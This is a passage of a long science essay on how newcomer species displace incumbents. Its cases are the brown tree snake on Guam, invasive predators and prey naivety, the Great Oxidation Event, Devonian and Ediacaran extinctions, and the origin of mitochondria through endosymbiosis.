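Before the Second World War, Guam's only snake was a small burrower that people often mistook for an earthworm. The brown tree snake climbs well, hunts at night and eats many kinds of vertebrates. It probably arrived soon after the war in salvaged military equipment from the New Guinea area, according to Fritts and Rodda (1998) in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that the population began with ten snakes or fewer, possibly a single pregnant female.

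The snakes spread slowly from the harbour. Birds disappeared from southern Guam in the 1950s and 1960s, and in the 1970s the island's wildlife agency stopped surveying there because no native birds or bats were left. A visiting herpetologist caught a snake at the northern tip in 1968, but residents there did not notice snakes until around 1982. By 1985 one northern site had about 100 snakes per hectare.

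Most bird populations in northern Guam collapsed between about 1976 and 1986. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) reports that declines of at least 90% took an average of 8.9 years along roadside survey routes and only 1.6 years at one forest site. The table, based on Fritts and Rodda's list, shows what had happened to Guam's 13 native forest birds by 1998.

| Status in 1998 | Species |
|---|---|
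| Lost for reasons other than the snake | Micronesian megapode |
| Extinct worldwide | Guam flycatcher |
| Alive only in captivity or after release elsewhere | Guam rail, Guam's form of the Micronesian kingfisher |
| Gone from Guam, but the species survived on other islands | Bridled white-eye, rufous fantail, Micronesian honeyeater, Mariana fruit dove, white-throated ground dove, nightingale reed-warbler |
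| Still on Guam | Island swiftlet (low hundreds), Micronesian starling (about 50), Mariana crow (fewer than 20) |

The snake was probably the main cause of every loss after the megapode's, though its role in the reed-warbler's loss is less certain. The last swiftlets nested in a cave, on a smooth ceiling that snakes apparently could not climb. The starlings survived in an urban area.

### Disease, pesticides and other suspects

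At first, disease and pesticides seemed more likely causes than the snake, since no one had ever shown that a snake had caused an extinction. People had also used DDT and similar chemicals heavily on Guam for decades. McCoid's *Brown tree snake (Boiga irregularis) on Guam* (1991) reports that pesticides did not explain the losses, citing a one-page paper in *Nature*, *Pesticides and the decline of Guam's native birds* (1985). Fritts and Rodda add that contamination should have been fading before most of the northern birds disappeared, and that lizards sampled in the 1980s did not have high pesticide levels.

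For *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna* (1986), Julie Savidge examined 105 dead birds for viruses, bacteria and parasites and found no infection that could explain the decline of Guam's birds. She also brought in healthy birds from the US mainland and the nearby island of Saipan and kept them where native birds still lived. She exposed 106 of them to mosquitoes and other possible carriers of disease and protected 80. About a third received a drug that weakens the immune system, which should have made any infection easier to detect. The exposed birds did not die at a significantly higher rate than the protected ones.

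The evidence that the snake caused the decline was much stronger. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, found that the birds' range had shrunk as the snake's had grown. When she baited traps with birds, snakes took many of them in areas where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild birds were stable. Bird populations on neighbouring islands without the snake had held up. Small mammal numbers had also fallen by 94% in fields on Guam where other researchers had trapped before the snakes came, which a bird disease would not explain.

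Habitat loss is a weak alternative explanation for the disappearance of the forest birds. Wartime bombing and construction cleared much land, but no forest species disappeared then. The birds vanished later, while many clearings were growing back. They had also lived with frequent typhoons throughout their history.

Although Fritts and Rodda blame the snake for other losses on Guam, they suspect that the introduced musk shrew caused the pelagic gecko's decline there. The gecko disappeared from Saipan and Tinian, which had the shrew but no established snakes, and remained fairly common on Rota, which had neither.

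### Why the snake did not starve

A predator with only one kind of prey normally becomes rarer as the prey does, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. The snakes on Guam could eat lizards and rats instead. Fritts and Rodda estimate that in the mid-1990s each hectare of northern forest held about 3 kilograms of snakes and 31 kilograms of their main prey. More than half of that prey was one introduced lizard species, the curious skink. They think snakes limited to native prey would have had almost nothing to eat there by 1985.

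The loss of large prey hurt the snakes. After 1985 their numbers fell and many were emaciated, but the survivors increasingly hunted on the ground by day, when skinks are active there. Part of the evidence comes from power cuts, because a larger share of the snakes electrocuted on power lines now died in daylight.

A short model shows why the second food source matters so much. Let N be the number of native birds per hectare, S the number of skinks and P the number of snakes:

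dN/dt = N(r − aP)

dS/dt = S[s(1 − S/K) − cP]

dP/dt = P(eaN + ecS − m)

Here r and s are the rates at which birds and skinks multiply without snakes, and K is the number of skinks the land can support. The constants a and c measure how easily a snake catches each kind of prey, e is the number of new snakes per animal eaten, and m is the snakes' death rate.

Without skinks, the snakes decline once N falls below m/(ea), and the birds recover when P falls below r/a. The birds could still die out by chance while they were rare, but the equations do not drive them to zero. With skinks, the snakes can live without any birds. The skinks settle at S* = m/(ec), and the snakes at

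P* = (s/c)(1 − S*/K).

The last few birds then change in number at a rate of r − aP*. If aP* is greater than r, the birds die out and the snakes survive.

Suppose s is 2 a year, c is 0.02 and S* is half of K, which gives 50 snakes per hectare. A bird with r = 0.5 and a = 0.02 declines at a rate of 0.5 a year, so a population of 10,000 takes about 18 years to fall to one. A warier bird with a = 0.005 survives among the same 50 snakes. Naivety raises a, and the skinks keep P high. If K doubles, the snakes eat the extra skinks, so the number of skinks stays the same and the snakes rise to 75 per hectare.

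This is the test of whether a species can increase when rare, which also decides the outcome between two competitors. Ecologists call the effect apparent competition because the skinks harm the birds much as a competitor would, but without taking their food. *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* proves that, in models of this type, a new prey species, once established, always increases the number of predators and reduces any surviving native prey.

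Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, is a rough historical test. People brought cats soon after discovering the island in 1810, yet its native parakeet survived alongside them for decades. Rabbits arrived in 1879 and gave the cats another source of food, and by 1890 the parakeet was extinct. The rabbits also fed wekas, predatory birds that people had introduced in 1872, so the cats may not have been the only cause.

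Extra prey can also draw attacks away from native species. *Medium-sized exotic prey create novel food webs* found that the most heavily eaten native prey made up about 17% of predators' diets in places with introduced rabbits or hares, compared with 24% in places without them. But if each predator eats the same amount, total losses of native prey still rise once predators become about 1.4 times as numerous. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt similarly describes how a varied diet kept human hunters' numbers up while they hunted some mammals to extinction.

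### How much damage introduced predators do

Guam is an extreme case of a common pattern. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (2004), studied 220 islands and found that a bird species was more likely to have disappeared from islands with more kinds of introduced predatory mammals. The effect was greater for birds found only on islands, as we would expect if naivety made birds more vulnerable.

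*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links 30 species of introduced mammalian predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of recent extinctions in these groups. According to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, rodents contributed to 75 extinctions and cats to 63.

These counts do not show whether introduced predators do more harm than native ones. Blackburn (2019) found that native species contributed to less than 3% of recorded animal extinctions, and introduced species to about a third. This fits the naivety explanation, but native species that could easily eliminate their neighbours may have done so long before anyone kept records.

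Experiments avoid that problem. *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations* (Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues, 2007) combined 80 field experiments that changed the numbers of predatory mammals or birds. Introduced predators had twice as large an effect on prey as native ones. Surprisingly, the largest effects were on mainlands, but every mainland experiment with introduced predators came from Australia. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (Wallach and Lundgren, 2025) argues that the result was driven by four papers on poison baiting, which lacked data on the predators themselves. The doubling is therefore uncertain, although Paolucci (2013) also found, on land and in water, that introduced predators and plant-eaters had more negative effects than native ones.

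### Where naivety predicts harm and where it does not

The ecologists Cox and Lima argued in 2006 that if naivety explains the damage, introduced predators should do less harm where prey already know similar ones. The large continents have exchanged animals many times, so most of their land species have met something like a cat, a fox or a weasel. Lakes and rivers are more like islands because fish seldom cross from one to another. Freshwater prey should therefore be more naive than prey on land or in the sea.

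According to The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, introduced predators threaten comparatively few species in the Americas, Europe, Africa and mainland Asia. The Nile perch, introduced to Lake Victoria in the 1950s, contributed to the loss of perhaps 200 species of small fish there within a few decades, though pollution also harmed them. When those fish became scarce, the perch ate mostly shrimps and its own young.

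Australia is the exception among continents. It was isolated for some 60 million years and has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788. Wallach and Lundgren doubt that cats and foxes were the main cause, but accept that the losses cluster among animals of the size these predators hunt. *Distinctive diets of eutherian predators in Australia* gives that range as 35 grams to 5.5 kilograms. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) rejects their review and argues from several kinds of evidence that cats and foxes contributed to most of the extinctions. That view is more likely, given the size pattern and the species that survive only on islands without these predators.

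Bandicoots, small digging marsupials, provide a closer test. Dingoes reached mainland Australia several thousand years ago but never Tasmania. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that mainland bandicoots avoid domestic dogs, while Tasmanian bandicoots still do not after about two centuries of contact.

Other results fit less well. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* combined 274 studies of marine snails and bivalves and found that their defensive responses to introduced predators were about a quarter as strong as their responses to native ones (0.25 against 1.01 on a standard scale). Naivety is evidently common in the sea, yet introduced predators have caused few known extinctions there. In Australia, introduced black rats harmed native skinks no more than native predators typically would, perhaps because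 the skinks were already familiar with native rats.

Even on Guam, tameness was a poor predictor of which lizards survived. In the one behavioural test there, the native mourning gecko fled from a simulated predator 37% of the time, while the house gecko, which was probably introduced in ancient times, fled 76% of the time. Both remained abundant. The mourning gecko may be too small to interest most snakes. The green anole comes from a continent full of snakes, but it sleeps on the ends of twigs, where brown tree snakes search at night. At one site it made up 52% of the lizards in snakes' stomachs but only 4% of those that researchers caught, and it soon disappeared from the area. A lizard's size and where it sleeps may therefore matter as much as whether its ancestors had met snakes.

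### Prey that adapted within decades

*When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* points out that no predator can stay new forever, because prey that do not die out learn or adapt. Some prey have done so quickly. Red fire ants from South America reached Alabama in the 1930s, and a dozen of them can kill a fence lizard in about a minute. Tracy Langkilde reported in 2009 that lizards from places with a long history of fire ants had longer hind legs than lizards from places without the ants, and more often twitched the ants off and ran. The behaviour may partly reflect the lizards' experience during their own lives.

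People released the cane toad in Australia in 1935. It is poisonous, so snakes that have never met one endanger themselves by attacking it. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine found in 2006 that red-bellied black snakes from areas with toads resisted the poison better and were less willing to eat toads than snakes from areas without them. They could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads, and repeated small doses of poison did not build up resistance. These differences therefore probably evolved, in fewer than 23 generations.

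Northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, fared much worse against the same toads and vanished from large areas as the toads spread. A few populations in Queensland survived, and their captive-born young tend to avoid toads, so some quolls probably inherited this avoidance.

Population size and time help explain why some species adapt and others die out. If one animal in a hundred has a useful defence, a population of 100,000 starts with 1,000 such animals, while an island population of 200 starts with two, and an accident could easily kill both. Fence lizards and black snakes also had decades to adapt. At the Guam forest site where birds declined by 90% in 1.6 years, a bird that bred once a year had time for one or two generations.

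A species must also be able to make the change it needs to survive. A black snake can survive by not eating toads, but a bird that recognises a tree snake still needs somewhere safe to sleep and nest. When a predator that their ancestors faced returns, prey can regain their wariness within a generation.

Conservationists are trying to give naive prey more time to adapt. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* attributes many losses to poor defences combined with dense predator populations. Exposing prey to only a few predators may let warier prey survive and breed. In South Australia, researchers kept bilbies, rabbit-sized marsupials, in a large fenced area with a few cats. These bilbies became warier than others kept without cats, and more of them survived when the researchers moved both groups to a place where cats were common.

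## The Great Oxidation Event and displacement through environmental change

A newcomer that changes the air, the water or the sea floor can harm species it never meets, whereas the brown tree snake had to catch every bird it killed. Eating different food does not protect an incumbent from such changes. Ecologists call organisms that alter their surroundings this way ecosystem engineers. The most far-reaching case is the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen from cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. There is little evidence that it caused a mass extinction, though popular accounts often call it Earth's first.

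### How oxygen built up

Older photosynthetic bacteria took electrons from substances such as iron, hydrogen or sulphide. Cyanobacteria took them from water, which is available almost everywhere, and released oxygen as waste:

CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

CH₂O stands for organic matter. When it decays in the presence of oxygen, the reaction runs backwards and uses up the oxygen. A surplus of oxygen remains only if some organic matter escapes decay, usually because sediment buries it. Today about a thousandth of the organic matter that photosynthesis produces escapes decay.

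For a time, iron and volcanic gases absorbed the surplus. Seawater without oxygen can hold a great deal of dissolved iron, which oxygen turns into rust:

4Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 10H₂O → 4Fe(OH)₃ + 8H⁺

Volcanoes also released hydrogen, which combines with oxygen to form water. Suppose the burial of organic matter leaves a surplus of 10 units of oxygen a year, and iron and gases can absorb 11. Oxygen then remains a trace gas. If the surplus rises to 12, one unit a year accumulates until something else, such as the weathering of rocks, absorbs more. A fairly small change can therefore transform the atmosphere. The geochemists Alcott and Poulton describe the event as a tipping point of this kind, and say that local patches of oxygen existed in the sea several hundred million years earlier.

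Researchers still debate what caused oxygen to rise. Changes in the Earth's mantle or crust may have reduced the supply of gases that react with oxygen. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* found that phosphorus, a nutrient that limits growth in the sea, rose and fell with chemical signs of photosynthesis, and concluded that phosphorus likely contributed to the event.

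Geologists date the Great Oxidation Event mainly from sulphur isotopes (sulphur atoms of different weights). In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light splits volcanic sulphur gases and leaves an unusual mixture of these isotopes in the rocks. That pattern disappears once oxygen exceeds about a millionth of its present level. Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019), in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, put its disappearance between 2.43 and 2.33 billion years ago. But *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* reports that in Western Australia the pattern came and went several times and lasted until after 2.31 billion years ago. Erosion of older rocks may have carried the old pattern into newer sediments.

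Researchers are even less certain how long iron and gases kept oxygen from accumulating. Many think cyanobacteria were producing oxygen hundreds of millions of years before it built up. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, argue that production began only shortly before the buildup, and cite a simple model in which, within about 100,000 years, oxygen overwhelms everything that absorbs it. Even 100,000 years would give microbes that divide once a week about five million generations to adapt.

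### Why oxygen harms anaerobes

Before the event, nearly all organisms were anaerobes, which live without oxygen. Inside a cell, oxygen takes single electrons from molecules that carry them as part of normal metabolism and becomes superoxide, which is more reactive and more harmful. According to Trost and colleagues, oxygen also damages clusters of iron and sulphur atoms that many enzymes need. Enzymes with such a cluster exposed at the surface stop working. Clusters deeper inside a protein can survive, and one of the enzymes mammals use to respire contains eight of them.

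Oxygen also destroyed some of what anaerobes lived on, including dissolved iron and hydrogen, and it created competitors for them. An organism that uses oxygen can get up to 16 times as much usable energy from its food, according to *Thriving in Oxygen While Preventing ROS Overproduction* (2022). So even an anaerobe that tolerated some oxygen could lose its food to a neighbour that used oxygen.

Oxygen harmed the cyanobacteria too. Many of them depend on nitrogenase, an enzyme that turns nitrogen gas into a form cells can use, and oxygen disables it. Trost and colleagues think this held the atmosphere at about 2% oxygen, compared with 21% today, until land plants spread. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* reports that cyanobacteria from old lineages grew faster under a simulated early, oxygen-free atmosphere.

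### Was it a mass extinction?

*Thriving in Oxygen While Preventing ROS Overproduction* states flatly that the Great Oxidation Event led to the first massive extinction. West (2022), in *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, calls it a death sentence for "anaerobic animals", but the first animals appeared well over a billion years later. West also suggests that oxygen reached a pressure of perhaps 200 mmHg, which is higher than today's 160 or so, whereas most estimates put oxygen at only 1–10% of its present level for almost two billion years after the event. The report on the cyanobacteria experiment says more cautiously that the event "is thought to have caused" a large-scale extinction.

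Counting the losses would require fossils of many kinds of microbes from before and after the event. Few microbes fossilise, and most that do are simple spheres and threads that could belong to several unrelated groups. The oldest fossils that Trost and colleagues accept as cyanobacteria are about 1.9 billion years old, so no fossils they accept from the time of the event show even the cyanobacteria.

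The case for a mass extinction therefore rests on indirect evidence. Oxygen could kill unprotected cells, but its toxicity doesn't show how many lineages lacked protection or an oxygen-free habitat. Today's strict anaerobes have some of the enzymes that break down superoxide and related substances, possibly inherited from ancestors that lived before oxygen was common. Family trees based on genes contain only lineages with living descendants, so a group that died out 2.4 billion years ago would not appear in them.

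*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* describes a modern comparison, a sulphur-rich spring in Oklahoma. The microbes in its oxygen-free sediment were far more diverse than those in the water exposed to oxygen. This may show the kind of diversity that oxygen removed from the Earth's surface. But sediment often contains more kinds of microbes than water does for reasons unrelated to oxygen, and the spring's anaerobes belong to lineages that survived.

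### Bacteria that adapted to oxygen

Gene trees are more informative about how the survivors adapted. In *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025) built a family tree of 1,007 bacteria and estimated which genes each ancestor had. They then used a machine-learning program trained on living bacteria to predict from those genes whether each ancestor could grow in oxygen. They found 84 changes from anaerobic to aerobic life. Most came after the Great Oxidation Event, but at least three came before it, the earliest by about 900 million years. If these estimates are right, some bacteria could use oxygen when it existed only in traces or local patches, and tolerance of oxygen may have helped cyanobacteria to start producing it.

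After the event, lineages that used oxygen split into new ones faster than anaerobes did. In *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event* (2023), a preliminary version of their study, Davín and colleagues attributed this partly to the selective extinction of early anaerobes. But new habitats with oxygen could produce the same difference without more anaerobes dying out. The preliminary version also counted 16 early changes, so the number depends heavily on the analysis. Philip Hugenholtz, who worked on the study, said in *The Scientist* article *Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth's Oxygen Boom* that he would like to see it repeated with more genomes.

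Trost and colleagues reject the early dates. They mapped the enzymes that consume oxygen during respiration onto a dated tree and concluded that these enzymes arose only after oxygen began to accumulate. However, they assumed that no usable oxygen existed before then. Where the tree suggested an older origin, they attributed it to bacteria later acquiring the gene from other bacteria. They also object that Davín and colleagues relied on disputed chemical evidence for oxygen 3.2 billion years ago. Each result therefore depends partly on assumptions about the geological evidence.

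Both teams agree that oxygen use spread mainly after the Great Oxidation Event, largely through gene transfer between lineages. In Trost and colleagues' data, the spread peaked between about 1.8 and 1.6 billion years ago. Many anaerobic incumbents therefore have oxygen-breathing descendants, including the bacteria that became mitochondria. This does not fit well with the idea that the old lineages simply died out and a new one replaced them.

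### The fall in productivity

The best measurement of a biological collapse comes from the end of the event, more than 300 million years after oxygen first accumulated. Hodgskiss and colleagues studied minerals from the Belcher Islands in northern Canada that contain sulphate formed about 2.018 billion years ago. Reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas slightly short of the isotope oxygen-17. Photosynthesis reduces this shortage by adding oxygen that doesn't have it. When rocks weather, some oxygen from the air becomes part of sulphate, so a larger shortage in the mineral points to less photosynthesis.

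The shortage averaged 0.18 parts per thousand in 81 measurements from the event and 0.68 in 86 measurements from the period that followed. The size of the implied fall in photosynthesis depends on how much oxygen the air contained.

| Oxygen during the event (share of today's) | Oxygen afterwards | Fall in photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same as afterwards | Unchanged | More than 5-fold |
| 1–10% | 0.1–1% | About 10-fold |
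| 10–100% | 0.1–1% | Nearly 200-fold |

Hodgskiss and colleagues consider the middle row more likely than the last. They blame a shortage of nutrients, most likely phosphorus.

Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* presented the result as a loss of life probably greater than the one that ended the dinosaurs. That may be true of the amount of life, but the minerals do not show how many kinds of organisms disappeared. The decline also does not fit the popular story, because cyanobacteria, the newcomers, did most of the photosynthesis that released oxygen. The measurement therefore mainly shows a decline in their activity, at a time when oxygen was probably falling. There is less evidence of a collapse when oxygen first rose. The phosphorus study links that period to bursts of productivity, and Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018) argue in *Nitrogen fixation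 sustained productivity* that microbes kept the sea productive afterward by capturing nitrogen from the air.

### Did cyanobacteria freeze the Earth?

Cyanobacteria may have harmed other organisms by cooling the planet. The Sun was about a sixth dimmer than it is today, and methane, a strong greenhouse gas that oxygen destroys, may have helped keep the oceans from freezing. In 2005 Robert Kopp, Joseph Kirschvink and colleagues proposed that the evolution of cyanobacteria had set off a "snowball Earth", in which ice reached the tropics. Freitas-Groff lists this among possible cases of a biological innovation causing mass extinction.

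Glaciers certainly existed at about the right time. Rocks in Canada contain three separate layers of glacial debris from this period, and similar deposits in South Africa seem to have formed near the equator. But a single, permanent rise in oxygen does not easily explain several ice ages. In Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, Poulton describes a cycle that might explain them. In this cycle, rising oxygen cools the planet and ice covers the sea. Cyanobacteria then produce less oxygen, and volcanic greenhouse gases eventually melt the ice.

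Nobody knows how much methane the air contained, so the size of the cooling is uncertain. Fresh volcanic rock in the tropics could also have cooled the Earth, because its weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air. A link between oxygen and at least one of the ice ages is plausible. It is unclear whether the ice eliminated many microbial lineages, and there is no count of those losses either.

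### Where anaerobes live now

Anaerobes lost most of the Earth's surface but kept an enormous territory beneath it. Oxygen penetrates mud slowly, and microbes near the top consume it on the way down. If they consume it at a steady rate, it reaches a depth of about

z = √(2DC/R)

Here D measures how fast oxygen diffuses through the mud, C is its concentration in the water above, and R is the rate at which microbes consume it. For a productive coast, reasonable values are 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ square metres a day for D, 0.25 moles per cubic metre for C and 2 moles per cubic metre a day for R. The oxygen then runs out about 5 millimetres down. With a tenth as much oxygen in the water, it would run out after 1.5 millimetres. By consuming the oxygen, microbes near the surface protect the anaerobes below them. In parts of the open ocean where little food reaches the bottom, oxygen penetrates many metres.

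In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for 450 billion, bacteria for 70 billion, archaea (single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria) for 7 billion and animals for 2 billion. Most of the bacteria and archaea in this estimate live deep underground, where there is usually no oxygen. The Deep Carbon Observatory, an international research programme, published a lower estimate for deep life in the same year, 15 to 23 billion tonnes, which is still roughly ten times as much as all animals. Neither estimate separates anaerobes from other microbes. Many deep microbes are barely active and may take centuries or longer to divide, and many live on buried organic matter that came from photosynthesis at the surface.

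Animals later provided new oxygen-free habitats. An adult human carries roughly 40 trillion bacteria, most of them anaerobes in the large intestine. Davín and colleagues found hints that anaerobes have diversified faster than oxygen users over roughly the last 200 million years, perhaps in guts and rotting plants, although their tree has few branching points from that period. Many bacteria that went back to living without oxygen now live only inside hosts. Some of today's anaerobes therefore descend from oxygen users rather than from anaerobes that survived in refuges all along.

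Clearly, the incumbents lost their dominance and many of their lineages survived. We may never know how many others died out.

### Land plants and the Late Devonian extinctions

The extinctions that Richards and colleagues attribute partly to plants mainly affected sea life, including reef-builders, trilobites and armoured fish. None of these animals competed with trees, but in the 1990s the geologist Thomas Algeo and the palaeobotanist Stephen Scheckler described how trees could still have harmed them. Forests with deep roots appeared about 385 million years ago. Roots break up rock and release phosphorus, which rivers carry to the sea. Algae then multiply, and when they die, their decay uses up the oxygen in the water. Faster weathering and the burial of plant matter also remove carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the climate.

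Several observations fit this explanation. Black shale, which often forms where bottom water lacks oxygen, is widespread from this time. In 2022 Matthew Smart, Gabriel Filippelli and colleagues reported pulses of phosphorus in ancient lake beds in Greenland and Scotland that coincided with signs that trees were spreading.

The timing fits less well. Trees spread over tens of millions of years, but the worst losses came in two much shorter crises, about 372 and 359 million years ago. Volcanic eruptions could explain sudden crises more easily, and large eruptions occurred in Siberia at roughly the right time. Sperling (2022) emphasises vast eruptions as a cause of low oxygen in the sea over the past 400 million years. It is also uncertain how much of the decline extinction caused. Richard Bambach, Andrew Knoll and Steve Wang argued in 2004 that the failure of new genera to appear reduced diversity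 more than extinction did. Plants probably made the seas more vulnerable to losing their oxygen, but they are a weaker explanation for the crises themselves.

### Burrowing animals and the Ediacaran organisms

The Ediacaran organisms were soft-bodied and often shaped like fronds, discs or quilted mats. They lived from about 574 to 539 million years ago, mostly on or near a sea floor covered by firm mats of microbes. Freitas-Groff suggests that burrowing worms may have caused their extinction. Burrowers could have broken up the mats and stirred the mud, leaving the older organisms without a firm surface or their usual food.

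The two groups overlapped. In 2015 Simon Darroch and colleagues reported that one of the last Ediacaran communities, in Namibia, had unusually few species and occurred alongside traces of more active animals. They thought gradual replacement by such animals was more likely than a sudden environmental disaster. Burrows also became deeper and more varied as the Cambrian period began.

In 2022 Scott Evans and colleagues found that about 80% of Ediacaran genera disappeared around 550 million years ago. This earlier loss is harder to attribute to burrowers because it came before most of the increase in burrowing. The survivors tended to have a large surface area relative to their volume, which helps an organism absorb oxygen when it is scarce. This suggests that oxygen in the sea had fallen. *Seawater barium and sulfide removal improved marine habitability for the Cambrian Explosion* argues from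 rocks about 521 million years old that oxygen later rose and removed substances harmful to animals.

Cambrian rocks in China and Canada preserve soft-bodied animals in great detail but contain very few possible Ediacaran survivors, so most of the group had probably died out by then. Without this evidence, the lack of later fossils might only mean that burrowers had destroyed the microbial mats that helped to preserve soft bodies. Burrowers may have helped to kill off a community that falling oxygen had already reduced. They may have done this by disturbing the sea floor, although the early ones mixed only the top few centimetres of mud in most places, and by eating or outcompeting the last Ediacaran organisms.

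## Mitochondria and merger as an alternative to displacement

In the cases so far, the newcomer and the incumbent remained separate organisms. About two billion years ago, however, a bacterium began living inside the cell of another microbe, an arrangement called endosymbiosis, and the two eventually became a single organism. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which provide most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. They have lost nearly all their genes and can no longer live on their own.

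### Evidence that two microbes merged

Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells keep their DNA in a nucleus. They include all animals, plants and fungi, and many single-celled organisms. In 1967 the American biologist Lynn Sagan, later known as Lynn Margulis, argued that eukaryotes arose through symbiosis and that mitochondria had once been free-living bacteria. Nautilus' *The unique merger that made you and ewe and yew* describes the fierce criticism Margulis faced until genetic studies supported the idea.

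Mitochondria have their own DNA and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. Some ribosomal genes change so slowly that researchers can compare them across distant relatives. According to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*, these genes in plant mitochondria suggested that mitochondria came from the alphaproteobacteria, a large class of bacteria common in soil and seawater. Mitochondria also have two membranes, as alphaproteobacteria do, and their inner membrane contains cardiolipin, a fat typical of bacteria.

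The other partner, an archaeon, took longer to identify. In 2015, researchers sequencing DNA from deep-sea mud found its closest known relatives, the Asgard archaea. Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira report in *Asgard archaea* (2026) that this group has hundreds of genes previously known only from eukaryotes. The few Asgard archaea grown in the laboratory have long protrusions and depend on other microbes, but have no visible internal compartments.

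The membranes are harder to explain. Archaea and bacteria build theirs from different fats, and eukaryotes have the bacterial kind. If the host was an archaeon, its descendants must have replaced their membranes. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* describes an alternative in which a bacterium first engulfed an Asgard archaeon, which lost its own membrane, and a second endosymbiosis produced mitochondria. But some archaea seem to have genes for making bacterial fats, so a gradual change is also possible.

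### How the partnership may have begun

*Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* (Martin, Garg and Zimorski, 2015) counts more than 20 versions of the theory. In one of the best known, the hydrogen hypothesis of William Martin and Miklós Müller (1998), the bacterium released hydrogen and carbon dioxide as waste, and the archaeon lived on these gases. An archaeon that covered more of the bacterium's surface captured more hydrogen, and eventually one enclosed its partner completely. The bacterium could then no longer reach its food, so the pair survived only because the archaeon acquired genes for taking up food and passing it to the bacterium.

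In the hydrogen hypothesis, the host and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion had little niche overlap, and the waste of one fed the other. In other accounts, the host was a predator that swallowed the bacterium without digesting it, or the bacterium was a parasite that forced its way in. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* objects that a host living on the same food as the bacterium would have competed with it.

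Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, tried to establish the order of events by dating gene duplications, because no branching point in a family tree marks the merger itself. After a cell copies a gene, the two copies gradually diverge, and their differences give a rough date for the duplication. The team analysed 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria.

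| Event | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| Host lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Mitochondrial lineage splits from its closest known bacterial relatives | 2.37–2.13 |
| Merger under way | About 2.2 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

About 85% of the duplications of archaeal genes came before the merger. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus. Their conclusion contradicts the hydrogen hypothesis, in which the merger came first and made later complexity possible.

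Chen, Stefely and colleagues (*Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, 2026) also found that mitochondria arrived late, but concluded that mitochondria in the last common ancestor could produce hydrogen as well as use oxygen. The partners could therefore have exchanged hydrogen even if the host was already complex. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (*Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, 2026) found no sign of the hydrogen-producing enzymes in their reconstruction of that ancestor, which they think needed oxygen.

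Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, disputes the late date. The bacterium's use of oxygen would have released reactive molecules inside a host with little protection against them. If these damaged the host's DNA, its genes would have changed unusually fast for a while, and their duplications would now look older than they are. An Asgard archaeon with a nucleus and the ability to engulf other cells would be strong evidence against his argument, but nobody has found one.

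Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection. Proteins that work in mitochondria look younger than other proteins even when their genes did not come from the bacterium, so a difference in mutation rate between the two partners' genes does not easily explain the pattern. A late merger currently has better support, but the dates are probably less certain than the table's narrow ranges suggest.

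Other microbes contributed genes too. Bernabeu and colleagues traced about 4% of the ancestor's protein families to alphaproteobacteria and 3% to Asgard archaea. Two other groups of bacteria supplied about 4% and 2%, one of them probably before the mitochondrion arrived. One third of the families had no identifiable relatives outside eukaryotes.

### From two organisms to one

Two organisms that exchange products are still separate, because either can leave or find another partner. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* explains that natural selection can start to act on the pair when offspring inherit both partners together more often than by chance. Joint inheritance is much more likely when one partner lives inside the other, but it is not guaranteed. If a cell containing two bacteria divides and each bacterium is equally likely to end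 up in either half, one half gets none 50% of the time. With ten bacteria, this happens in about 0.2% of divisions.

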